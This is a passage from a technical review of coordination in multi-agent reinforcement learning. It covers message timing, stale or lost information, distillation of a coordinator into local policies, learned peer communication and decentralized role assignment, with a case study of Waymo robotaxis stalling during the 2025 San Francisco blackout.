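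An agent-side trigger also needs a good test of which changes to report. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), search agents send a message when the entropy of their beliefs, a measure of uncertainty, changes by more than a threshold in one step. A robot that thinks a lost shelf is equally likely to be in any of four aisles has 2 bits of entropy. If it rules out two aisles, 1 bit remains, and the change may trigger a message. But if new evidence moves the robot in one step from 90% confidence in the north aisle to 90% confidence in the south aisle, its entropy doesn't change, so it would not report this important change on this test alone.

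Event triggers can also all fire at once. *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints* (2026) models a network that penalizes each message and can serve only a limited number of agents per step. If the packing station moves and all six robots need new roles, a link that serves two robots per step takes three steps to reach them all, and in the meantime some robots follow the new plan while others follow the old one. In the lane game, an agent that moves to its new lane could hit a teammate that has not yet been told to leave that lane. COPA's rule can produce the same mixture, because the coordinator uses it to decide separately for each agent whether to send a new vector.

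### Measuring how old information is

Communication engineers measure freshness with the age of information, t − U(t), where t is the current time and U(t) is the time stamp of the latest update received. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, object that this number keeps rising even while the receiver's information is perfectly correct. Simply counting errors has a different weakness, because it treats a machine that has been overheating for an hour like one that has just started. Their alternative, in its basic form, is

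(t − V(t)) × [1 if the receiver is wrong, 0 if it is right],

where V(t) is the last time the receiver was right. Applied to the robots' roles in the opening example, with signals at steps 20 and 30 and a change at step 25, the two measures give:

| Step | 20 | 24 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of information | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Age of incorrect information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

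The second measure is closer to what matters for roles, because a robot that drives the wrong way for longer has farther to come back. It is also harder to use, because a robot can work out the age of its role from a time stamp but can't tell whether the role is wrong without the information it is missing. In the model that Maatouk and colleagues analyse, the sender can tell when the receiver's information is wrong because it sees the true state and learns whether each message arrived. A coordinator with old reports can't tell, because it doesn't see the true state.

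The age of incorrect information is a more refined measure than the age of information, but it does not always give better results. In *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated robots that share limited wireless capacity. Their own measure multiplies a penalty for lateness by a penalty for error, with a deadline and a permitted error suited to each robot's task. It improved task reliability by about 33% compared with the age of information and about 44% compared with the age of incorrect information, so the age of information did better than the more refined measure.

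Time stamps are still useful. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) points out that agents may agree only because they all rely on equally old information. If all six robots received their roles at step 20, their agreement at step 29 that the north station is open is no evidence that it is still open.

*A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) calculates, for a simple case, how old a global view can be before an agent does better with its own fresh observations. Two independent sensors measure quantities that vary equally, and the goal is to estimate their current average. An old reading's correlation with the present value decays as exp(−τ/T), where τ is the reading's age and T is the coherence time, a measure of how slowly the quantities change. One fresh reading leaves half of the average's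 variance unexplained. Two old readings leave a share of 1 − exp(−2τ/T), which passes one half at τ ≈ 0.35T. If T is 100 steps, one fresh reading is therefore better than two readings that are more than 35 steps old. With six sensors, one fresh reading explains only a sixth of the variance, so the limit rises to about 0.90T.

Different facts can also go out of date at different speeds. Moeller and Krishnamachari give the example of two servers whose total workload changes slowly while the difference between them changes quickly. An old report is still useful for estimating the total workload after it is too old to use for deciding which server should take the next job. Likewise, a warehouse coordinator could send congestion warnings often and the location of the open station only rarely.

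COPA's players use both old global information and fresh local information. They must learn when an old signal is no longer worth following, and Lee and colleagues suggest attaching an age to each signal to make this easier.

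## What happens when agents trained on shared information lose it

In the cases discussed so far, signals go stale only because of the coordinator's schedule or the age of its reports. Links can also drop messages, and a coordinator can crash or get the facts wrong. How well the team then performs depends on what its agents have learned to do without help.

### Five failures and what a robot can do about them

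| Failure | What a warehouse robot notices | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The link drops a signal | A gap, then the next signal | Keep the last signal |
| Signals arrive late | Old time stamps, if the signals carry any | Follow the signal, give it less weight or ignore it |
| One robot loses its link | Silence | Keep the last signal, switch to a local policy or stop |
| The coordinator stops working | Silence | The same, or share observations with teammates it can reach directly |
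| The coordinator is wrong | Nothing unusual | Refuse signals that contradict what it sees, if it may |

Occasional losses act much like a longer coordination period. If the coordinator sends a signal every k steps and the link drops a share p of them at random, a robot waits k/(1 − p) steps on average between the signals it receives, or eight steps when k = 4 and half the signals are lost. Random losses will probably lower the reward more than COPA's threshold rule does at a similar message rate, because a bad link is as likely to drop an important update as a minor one.

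A robot that stops receiving messages from the coordinator can't tell from that alone whether its own link or the coordinator has failed. If it can still reach its teammates and they aren't receiving messages either, the coordinator is probably down. If only one robot is cut off, the coordinator may keep planning as if that robot will serve an aisle, so the coordinator also needs a way to detect that a robot has stopped reporting.

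Continuing to use the last signal works for short gaps but gets worse as the situation changes, as it did in the lane game without a coordinator. A local policy can respond to changes, but only if someone trained it for that purpose. A robot that stops in a narrow aisle blocks everything behind it, even though stopping seems the most cautious choice.

These fallbacks don't help if the robots don't know they need one. Suppose the coordinator's records show the north packing station as open when it is closed. All six robots receive prompt, consistent signals and drive north. The first to arrive can detect the mistake, but it needs the authority to refuse its role and a way to warn the others.

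### Hybrid execution and MARO

Researchers have studied lost information mostly in teams that share observations without a coordinator. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) extends the Dec-POMDP with a matrix C, whose entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that agent i receives agent j's observation at a given step. The agents share all observations when every entry is 1, and each agent has only its own when the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are 0.

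Since the agents don't know C in advance, a policy's score is its expected total reward J, averaged over the matrices it may meet:

J_μ(π) = E[J(π; C)], with C drawn from a distribution μ.

In the main tests, Santos and colleagues drew a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode and used it for every link. On average, half of the shared observations still arrived.

Their method, MARO, fills the gaps with predictions. In training, each agent's network receives everyone's observations. Alongside it, a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier inputs) learns to predict how each observation will change in the next step:

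next observation = current observation + predicted change.

During execution, every agent runs its own copy of this predictor because different agents miss different observations. If robot 1 last heard that robot 2 was at position 3.0 and the predicted change is 0.2 per step, robot 1 uses 3.2 and then 3.4 while the link is down. If a real observation of 3.5 then arrives, robot 1 uses that instead.

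### What happened when the links failed

The table shows average rewards with QMIX, where higher is better. Except in the first and last rows, the agents faced random link quality.

| What agents had in training | What they had during execution | SpeakerListener | HearSee | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own observations | The same | −24.9 | −62.2 | 0.55 |
| Everyone's observations | Zeros in place of missing ones | −40.5 | −67.4 | 0.25 |
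| Everyone's, with random losses (message dropout) | Zeros in place of missing ones | −25.2 | −29.2 | 0.58 |
| Everyone's observations (MARO) | Predictions in place of missing ones | −25.1 | −28.8 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's observations | Everyone's, with perfect links | −23.9 | −23.6 | 0.68 |

In SpeakerListener, the speaker knows which landmark is the target but can't move, and the listener can move but doesn't know the target. The speaker's actions are messages to the listener, so the pair can do well without sharing observations. Agents that never had shared observations came within one point of agents with perfect links. Agents that trained on shared observations and then lost some of them scored about 16 points lower, although they had more information than the agents that never had any.

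Sharing is essential in HearSee. One agent knows where the landmark is but not where it is itself, while the other sees both agents' positions but not the landmark. Agents with only their own observations do badly, and agents trained with perfect links do slightly worse. Message dropout and MARO both recover most of the benefit of sharing.

In foraging, MARO scored lower than both message dropout and agents that never shared anything. Santos and colleagues suggest this is because MARO's agents had never needed to rely almost entirely on predictions during training. When the researchers randomly dropped observations in training and let the predictor fill the gaps, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.60. The same change lowered MARO's score from −850.0 to −945.6 in a larger task with four agents, so they recommend deciding for each task whether to use it.

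Agents that trained on everyone's observations and then lost some of them did worse than agents that never had them in 15 of the study's 24 combinations of task and learning algorithm. Some of those differences are small. With QMIX, one of the four algorithms, the agents that lost information did worse in five of six tasks. With MAPPO, they did better on SpeakerListener, scoring −39.3 compared with −59.6 for those that never had it. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

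Message dropout can also fail. In foraging with MAPPO, it scored 0.02, while agents that used only their own observations scored 0.36. MARO was more dependable, matching or beating every alternative that lacked perfect links in 22 of the 24 combinations.

The tests favour sharing partly because Santos and colleagues assume that every link works at the first step. In HearSee the landmark doesn't move, so both agents learn where it is from one successful exchange at the start, and an agent with a good memory can use that location for the rest of the episode. A robot that starts its shift without a connection doesn't get this initial information.

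Second, they chose or designed tasks in which shared observations matter, after finding that sharing had no benefit in several standard ones. With QMIX, sharing everything changed the score from −380.2 to −373.8 in a standard task where agents spread out over landmarks and each agent could already see everything it needed. In foraging on a small grid, the score changed from 0.978 to 0.971. An operator should check whether sharing helps before spending money on a reliable link.

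### Why losing information can be worse than never having it

A policy that always receives an input during training has no reason to learn to act without it. Suppose one of two packing stations is open, with equal probability. A robot can guess which one from nearby traffic and is right 70% of the time, or it can follow a teammate's report, which is always right. Three robots train differently:

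- Robot A never receives reports. It learns to use the traffic and is right 70% of the time.
- Robot B receives a report at every step of training. It learns to follow the report, and nothing rewards it for watching the traffic. Without a report, it is right only 50% of the time.
- Robot C trains with random losses. It learns to follow the report when there is one and to use the traffic when there isn't.

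If a share r of the reports arrives during execution, robot B is right with probability r + 0.5(1 − r), and robot C with probability r + 0.7(1 − r). When half the reports arrive, B is right 75% of the time and C 85%. When only a tenth arrive, B drops to 55% and C to 73%. Robot B does worse than robot A whenever fewer than 40% of the reports arrive. Whether agents that lose shared information end up worse off than if they had never had it therefore depends on how much still arrives and how good the neglected local clues are. This may be one reason results differ between tasks.

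Real agents can do worse than robot B because they may mistake a missing input for real data. Santos and colleagues replaced missing observations with zeros, but in HearSee the landmark's position is a pair of coordinates, and (0, 0) is a real place. An agent that has never encountered a missing observation may drive there. The networks also have memory, so a false reading at one step can affect the agent's later actions.

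None of this contradicts the proof about ideal planners, because robot B learned its policy for perfect links and then had to use it with broken ones.

The same reasoning applies to a coordinator's signals. A COPA player has a strategy vector at every step of training, so it isn't trained to act without one. An obvious remedy would be to train players with a link that sometimes fails, or with a vector that means "no instructions", though the message-dropout results suggest this might not work with every algorithm.

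### Making a trained team more robust

Retraining a whole team for bad links takes a lot of resources, so later work tries to avoid it. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) froze the policies of StarCraft teams trained with perfect links, then dropped 90% of the messages. At that rate, a run of losses lasts ten steps on average. Their add-on, Herald, predicts each missing message from the receiver's history and the messages that did arrive.

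The table shows the percentage of battles won, over 1,000 battles per figure.

| Battle | Perfect links | Herald | MARO's predictor | Keep last message | Leave lost messages out | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units (8m) | 81.8 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 5 units of two types (2s3z) | 80.8 | 79.3 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| 3 units (3s_vs_3z) | 93.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
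| 5 units against 6 (5m_vs_6m) | 39.3 | 30.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 units (corridor) | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

Averaged over the five battles, Herald kept 92.1% of its win rate with perfect links. Replacing a lost message with the last one received was clearly worse than leaving it out in two battles and about the same in the other three. When five units faced six, the team won less often with old messages than with none. In fast fights, an old message can give the wrong position for a teammate that has since moved, and leaving the slot empty avoids that error.

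These agents can leave a message out because they combine messages with attention, so the remaining messages get more weight. Herald also uses this weighting to limit the damage from poor predictions. It estimates its confidence c in each prediction, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the predicted message's weight by c before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If a real message and a prediction would otherwise count equally and c is 0.25, the real message gets a weight of 0.8 and the prediction 0.2.

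In two of the battles, teams did worse with MARO's predictor than with messages left out. This was not a full test of MARO, because Hu and colleagues trained only the predictor and attached it to the frozen team, whereas MARO's agents and predictor normally train together. The study also included no teams trained without messages, so it can't show whether losing messages left these teams worse off than if they had never communicated.

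Delay raises a different problem, because the agent has a message and must decide whether to use it. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, compare a late message both with no message and with a timely one. The gain is the expected reward with the late message minus the expected reward without it. The cost measures how far the late message shifts the agent's action probabilities from what they would be with a timely one. The score is

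gain − λ × cost,

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. An agent asks a teammate for messages only if it predicts a positive score. With a gain of 1, a cost of 2 and λ = 1, the score is −1, so the agent doesn't ask, even though the late message would have been better than nothing. This caution makes sense if estimates of the gain are unreliable, since a timely message isn't available anyway. The method had a higher average score than rival communication methods in all the delayed settings that Gao and colleagues tested.

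They also prove a limit on the reward a team can lose to delay:

loss ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)] × E[Σ γᵗ √(Δₜ/2)].

R is the largest possible reward per step, and Δₜ measures the difference between the agent's action probabilities with a timely and with a late message at step t. If the late message leads to the same behaviour, Δₜ is 0 and the delay does no harm, however long it is. The limit is a weak guarantee. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a small Δₜ of 0.02 at every step, the limit is 2,000, although no two policies can differ by more than 200.

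Other researchers study messages that arrive damaged or shortened. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train agents to send messages that help predict the sender's next observation, and then compress the messages so heavily that some content is lost. They report that performance stays high. This is a milder test than cutting off communication entirely, because something still arrives at every step. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), much of the research on constrained communication concerns limited bandwidth rather than lost or delayed messages.

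Wrong messages need yet another defence. Herald predicts what a teammate's message should contain, compares the prediction with the message that arrived, and checks whether the other teammates' messages support the one received. If the message seems too unlikely, Herald treats it as lost. Hu and colleagues report that the team stayed robust under several kinds of attack, but they trained a separate checker for each kind, so an unfamiliar attack could be harder to catch. The check would also be weaker against a mistaken coordinator. A team usually has only one coordinator, so there are no others to compare its messages with, and if its records have been wrong all along, its new signals will fit its old ones.

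### A robotaxi fleet that waited for answers

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars have a local rule to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop. But Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and then wait for the answer.

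For the first few hours this caused no notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

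The count includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for confirmation. It also counts stops rather than cars, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

The effects reached beyond Waymo's passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo blocked its way, and a public transport vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, so the city had trouble reaching the people who could move the cars when it needed them.

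KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once. Suppose, with made-up rates, that each operator answers one request a minute and 100 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next request will wait over four minutes.

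The central service was overloaded but still running, and it wasn't a full coordinator, because it answered cars one at a time and didn't assign roles to a team. It is still a close real-world parallel to agents that depend on central help. The cars had a workable local policy, and Waymo reports in its first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a local policy is of limited use as a fallback if the agent needs permission to follow it. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, when it had fewer cars.

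Stopping also caused problems. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so some cars might have to be moved before others to clear the street. That is hard for a remote service that handles each car separately.

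A second case is less useful as evidence. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The simultaneous stop suggests a shared cause, but police cited only a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That doesn't establish whether a central service, a link or the cars' own software failed.

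In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, says the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". One broadcast of information replaces hundreds of separate requests for direction, which removes the queue. The cars still need a working connection to receive it, and a disaster that cuts the power may also cut the mobile network. A car that gets neither the broadcast nor an answer from remote assistance will need a policy it can follow on its own.

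## Replacing the coordinator with distillation, messages or temporary leaders

A coordinator gives agents information they lack and assigns them compatible roles. Researchers have found several ways to do one or the other without keeping a coordinator running during execution.

| Substitute | What the agents need while they act | What they can recover | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Their own histories | Facts that leave traces in those histories | Facts that leave no trace |
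| Messages between peers | Links to teammates and a common code | Facts that a teammate has seen | Facts that nobody on the team has seen |
| Temporary leaders | Links to nearby teammates | A summary of what the group sees | Anything outside the group's view |
| Roles that each agent computes | The same information and the same method | Roles that fit together | Any information they didn't already share |

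### Distillation

In distillation, a teacher with global information learns the task, and a student with local information learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. *CTDS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent a teacher network with unlimited sight and a student network that receives only what the agent will observe during execution. During training, the teachers choose the actions and learn from the team's reward, as in QMIX. Meanwhile, each student learns to match its teacher's score for every action by minimizing the squared difference between their scores. The designer discards the teachers after training.

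In five StarCraft battles with a very short sight range, plain QMIX won 25.4% of the time on average, the teachers 59.6% and the students 42.1%. Distillation recovered about half of what full sight added, but the share varied by battle. When two units fought 64 weak enemies, the students recovered 85% of the difference. In the MMM2 battle, they recovered only an eighth. They won 28.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the teachers and 20.6% for QMIX.

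Chen, Mao and colleagues (2022) argue in *PTDE* that each agent needs a different part of the global state. When they gave every agent the same processed version of it, the team won 2.6% of the time in one battle, compared with 14.0% for QMIX, which uses no global information in execution. PTDE instead turns the global state into a separate vector for each agent, using a network whose weights are set from that agent's local information. Once the team has learned to play with these vectors, a student network learns to predict each agent's vector from local information, and the agents use these predictions in execution.

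The table shows the percentage of StarCraft battles won, averaged over three training runs.

| Battle | QMIX | PTDE student | PTDE teacher | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 12.8 | 88.7 | 99.2 | 74.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 58.6 | 69.0 | 80.6 | 68.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 14.0 | 67.4 | 77.6 | 6.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 1.2 | 52.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| 3s_vs_8z | 35.5 | 57.6 | 99.0 | 49.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s7z | 0.0 | 63.1 | 71.0 | 0.0 |

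The students kept between 58% and 89% of their teachers' win rate. Their average was higher than COPA's in five of the six battles, although COPA's coach sees everything during execution. Two of those leads are well within the spread between training runs. The teams also never changed, whereas Liu and colleagues designed COPA for teams that do. Chen and colleagues say COPA gives all agents identical global information, but its coach sends each player its own vector, so it isn't clear how closely their version follows the original.

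PTDE trains the student only after the teacher has finished learning, so the student has a fixed target, whereas CTDS trains both at once. In two battles where Chen and colleagues compared them, PTDE's students kept 86% and 74% of their teachers' win rate, compared with 70% and 56% for CTDS's students. But PTDE's student predicts the vector from the agent's current observation, last action and ID number, so it can't use anything the agent saw earlier, although the rest of the agent's policy has a memory.

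### How PC3D handles teams of different sizes

CTDS and PTDE were built for teams of a fixed size. PC3D, which Akman and Kucharski published in May 2026, trains one policy for teams of many sizes. It extends MAPPO, and in training it works as follows:

1. A shared encoder turns each agent's current observation into a vector eⱼ.
2. Attention condenses these vectors into four or five tokens. Each token zₖ has a learned query qₖ and is a weighted average of the agents' vectors, zₖ = Σⱼ αₖⱼeⱼ, where the weight αₖⱼ is larger the better eⱼ matches qₖ. A team of ten gets as many tokens as a team of two.
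3. The central critic estimates the team's future reward from the tokens, so training pushes them to capture whatever affects that reward.
4. Each agent gets its own context cᵢ, a weighted average of the tokens in which those most similar to the agent's own vector count most.
5. The agent's policy network predicts this context from the agent's local history. An added loss penalises the distance between the prediction and cᵢ.

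The policy network also computes a gate g between 0 and 1, which controls how far the predicted context affects the agent's choice. If x is one of the numbers inside the policy network, the context supplies a scaling term m and a shift b, and the network replaces x with

x(1 + gm) + gb.

With x = 2, m = 0.5 and b = −0.4, a closed gate (g = 0) leaves x at 2, a half-open gate gives 2.3, and a fully open one gives 2.6. The gate has no separate training target and uses the team's reward to learn when the predicted context is worth using.

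PC3D's agents act on their own predictions throughout training and never receive the teacher's context, so removing the teacher does not change their inputs. PTDE's agents, by contrast, learn to play with accurate vectors and then have to use predicted ones.

Akman and Kucharski tested PC3D on a foraging game, the RWARE warehouse simulator, and Spread, in which agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Spread and the warehouse, they trained on teams of up to eight agents and tested on teams of nine and ten. In foraging, they trained on teams of up to six and tested on teams of seven and eight. Observations had the same length for every team size, so agents couldn't read the size off their input. The table shows average scores on the larger teams over five training runs, with the spread between runs.

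| Method | Spread | Foraging (×100) | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | −103.4 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 6.2 ± 3.0 |
| MAPPO | −86.1 ± 1.7 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 2.8 ± 1.6 |
| MAPPO with a critic for teams of any size | −84.4 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 2.8 |
| PC3D | −79.2 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 0.1 | 7.7 ± 2.7 |
| PC3D with the gate always closed | −83.0 ± 2.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 5.4 ± 2.1 |
| PC3D without the distillation loss | −80.7 ± 2.2 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 6.1 ± 2.9 |

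PC3D clearly beats MAPPO in Spread, where it leads by 7 points and the runs differ by only 1 or 2. In the warehouse, PC3D scores nearly three times as much as MAPPO, but MAPPO did unusually badly there, so IPPO is the better comparison. PC3D beats IPPO by about 1.6. That difference could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 1.8, given five runs each that vary by about 3.

PC3D was also ahead on the team sizes it had trained on. In Spread, it beat MAPPO by 6% on those sizes and by 8% on the larger teams. In the other two tasks, its percentage lead over the best rival was smaller on the larger teams. As with COPA, most of the benefit seems to come from better play in general rather than an ability to handle new team sizes.

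The last two rows of the table report tests of which parts of PC3D matter. Closing the gate, which stops the predicted context from affecting the agent's choices, lowered the score in all three tasks. Forcing the gate fully open did little harm in foraging but lowered scores in the other two. Removing the distillation loss changed little. Without it, the team kept about four fifths of its lead over MAPPO in Spread and did just as well in foraging. The warehouse score dropped from 7.7 to 6.1, which is again within the noise. The extra pathway in the policy network evidently helps, but these tests give only weak evidence that learning from a teacher is the reason.

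All three tasks use identical agents and keep the team fixed within an episode, so PC3D hasn't been tested in the situations that motivated COPA, where agents differ in skill and join or leave during a task. Akman and Kucharski left COPA out of their comparison because it needs a coordinator during execution, so nobody knows how much of a coach's benefit PC3D recovers. They say PC3D is least attractive when agents can communicate or receive global observations while they act.

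### What distillation can't recover

A student can infer only what its history gives evidence of. If each teammate is within a robot's view 1% of the time, a robot in a team of five has about 4 sightings per 100 steps, and a robot in a team of ten has about 9. After a few hundred steps it can estimate the size of its team fairly well, and distillation can teach it to do this. But no training can teach it to detect a switch of packing stations if its history contains no evidence of the switch.

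Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this. A student that minimises the squared error learns the average of the teacher's scores over everything the student can't see. Their proof assumes that the hidden information is independent of the student's history, in which case the history would reveal nothing about it. Without that assumption, the average gives more weight to the possibilities that fit the history:

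Q(h, a) = E[Q̂(h, h*, a) | h],

where Q̂ is the teacher's score, h the student's history and h* the hidden part. With two stations that are equally likely to be open, the teacher scores a trip to the open one at 1 and a trip to the closed one at 0, so the student scores both trips at 0.5.

Copying a teacher's scores can also stop a student from looking for missing information. Suppose a sign in the warehouse shows which station is open, and a successful delivery earns 1. Reading the sign lowers the reward by 0.2, and standing still for a step lowers it by 0.1. The teacher already knows which station is open and can deliver successfully after either action, so it scores reading the sign at 0.8 and standing still at 0.9. A student that copies these scores chooses to stand still rather than read the sign or guess, which scores 0.5. It still lacks the information at the next step, so it stands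 still again and never delivers anything. PC3D is less exposed to this problem because its agents learn their actions from the team's reward and take only the context from the teacher.

### Messages between peers

When an agent lacks information that a teammate has observed, the teammate can send it in a message. Designers can specify what the messages mean or let the agents learn a code. Learning a code is difficult because a message leads to a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly, and the receiver can't learn what messages mean until the sender uses them consistently.

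*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways for agents to learn what messages to send. In RIAL, sending a message is one more action that agents learn by trial and error. In DIAL, messages during training are real numbers that pass directly from one agent's network into another's, so the training algorithm can trace the receiver's error back through the message and calculate how the sender should change it. During execution, the agents round each number to a bit. Noise added to the messages in training pushes the numbers towards two extremes, so the rounding loses little information.

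In one test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. Four bits arrived in time to be used, enough to give each of the 10 digits its own code. DIAL's agents learned a binary code and reached the best possible score, while RIAL's failed to learn. Another test used a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a light on or off, and must announce when everyone has been there. Both methods found the best strategy with three prisoners, but with four, RIAL's agents did no better than agents without messages unless they shared one network.

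These teams were tiny, and the communication load rises as a team grows. If every robot messages every other, six robots send 6 × 5 = 30 messages per step and a hundred send 9,900. Choosing which messages to send is also hard, since six robots have 2³⁰, or over a billion, possible patterns of who sends to whom. According to *SCoUT* (2026), researchers typically demonstrate learned communication with 10 to 100 agents. SCoUT is designed for hundreds. It sorts the agents into a few loose groups and changes the groups only every K steps.

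More communication can reduce efficiency. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared one and two rounds of messages per step for five algorithms. A second round made the messages more focused and, for most algorithms, the agents more specialised, but the extra traffic lowered overall efficiency for all five. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviewed 29 publications and found no method that is best for every problem.

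Delay is another problem. *CoDe* (2025) warns that messages sent at different times can mislead agents so badly that they do worse than with no communication. In Gao and colleagues' method, agents request messages only when the expected gain outweighs the harm from delay. Each message includes a prediction of what the sender will observe in the next few steps, so that it is still relevant when it arrives.

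A learned code also works only within the team that learned it. In the digit game, there are about 29 billion ways to assign a different four-bit code to each of the ten digits, and most of them work equally well. Two agents from separately trained teams would probably use different codes and misread each other's messages. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) notes that agents trained only with copies of themselves may fail with unfamiliar teammates even when no messages are involved. More varied training can help. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents trained with copies of themselves across many environments and then cooperated with new partners, including people. But those agents needed only habits of cooperation and didn't have to learn another team's code. An operator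 who buys robots from several suppliers would do better to specify the message format.

### Temporary leaders

In SOG, a method by Shao and colleagues, agents take turns doing a small part of the coordinator's job. The researchers motivate it with an example in which three agents must press three buttons at the same time. The outer buttons are ten metres apart, the third is halfway between them, and each agent can see six metres. The agents at the outer buttons can't see each other, but the one in the middle can see both and tell each what the other is doing.

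Every few steps, SOG repeats the following procedure:

1. Each agent becomes a "conductor" with a fixed probability and invites every agent it can see.
2. An agent with several invitations picks one at random and replies with a short summary of its situation, which can be as little as three numbers.
3. The conductor averages the summaries, including its own, and returns the average to the whole group.
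4. Agents without an invitation act alone.

Training shapes the summaries to help predict the sender's actions over the next few steps and to leave out other details. A group of six needs 15 messages per round (five invitations, five replies and five averages), half the 30 needed for every member to message every other member once.

A failed conductor should affect only one group until the next election, whereas a failed coordinator affects everyone until someone repairs it. Shao and colleagues didn't test this because they assumed that every message arrives correctly and on time. Random election can also leave a round with no conductor. If each of six robots becomes a conductor with probability 1/3, there are two conductors on average, but about 9% of rounds have none.

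Averaging limits what a conductor can do. Everyone in the group receives the same message, so the conductor can't give identical robots different jobs. The average also doesn't show which robot reported what. If one robot sends (1, 0) and another sends (0, 1), the result is the same as if both had sent (0.5, 0.5). Agents use the group's message only at the step when it arrives. Between messages, each relies on its own summary and memory.

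The groups also have to suit the task. In a hunting game where it takes three predators to catch a prey, Shao and colleagues trained teams of three or four and tested teams of five or six. The team scored 9.9 with two groups on average, and about 7.4 with one or four. The two-group version did only slightly better than EMP, in which neighbours exchange messages without a conductor (10.0 compared with 9.4 in a separate set of runs), a gap smaller than the spread between runs. The choice of conductors may matter too, but both of the more elaborate election methods that Shao and colleagues tried need a central component to run the election. *Learning Bilateral Team Formation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still haven't agreed on how to form groups.

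### Agents that work out everyone's roles

If all agents have the same information, each can work out the whole team's roles and take its own. *Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Yang, Mehr and Schwager, 2021) applies this to two simulated robots that carry an object past two pedestrians. Each robot can lead, by pulling towards the destination, or follow, by copying the leader with less force. Each would rather leave the hard work to the other.

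At every role change, each robot simulates the possible combinations of role sequences and scores each one for each robot. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium and follows its own role sequence from it. With two roles and three periods, each robot has 2³ = 8 sequences, so there are 64 combinations to simulate. In the first test, the robots planned the whole trip at the start. The equilibrium had exactly one leader in each period, although no rule required this, and the robots swapped roles twice.

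In a second test, the robots chose new roles every five steps while looking 15 steps ahead. The table shows the costs (lower is better). The team cost counts time and closeness to pedestrians but not effort.

| Role assignment | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,093.8 | 1,053.6 | 729.9 |
| One plan at the start | 747.4 | 812.2 | 442.4 |
| New roles every five steps | 676.5 | 610.6 | 462.1 |

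Frequent changes saved both robots effort but made the team's result slightly worse, because each robot was optimizing its own objective. A coordinator that optimized only the team's result wouldn't make this trade.

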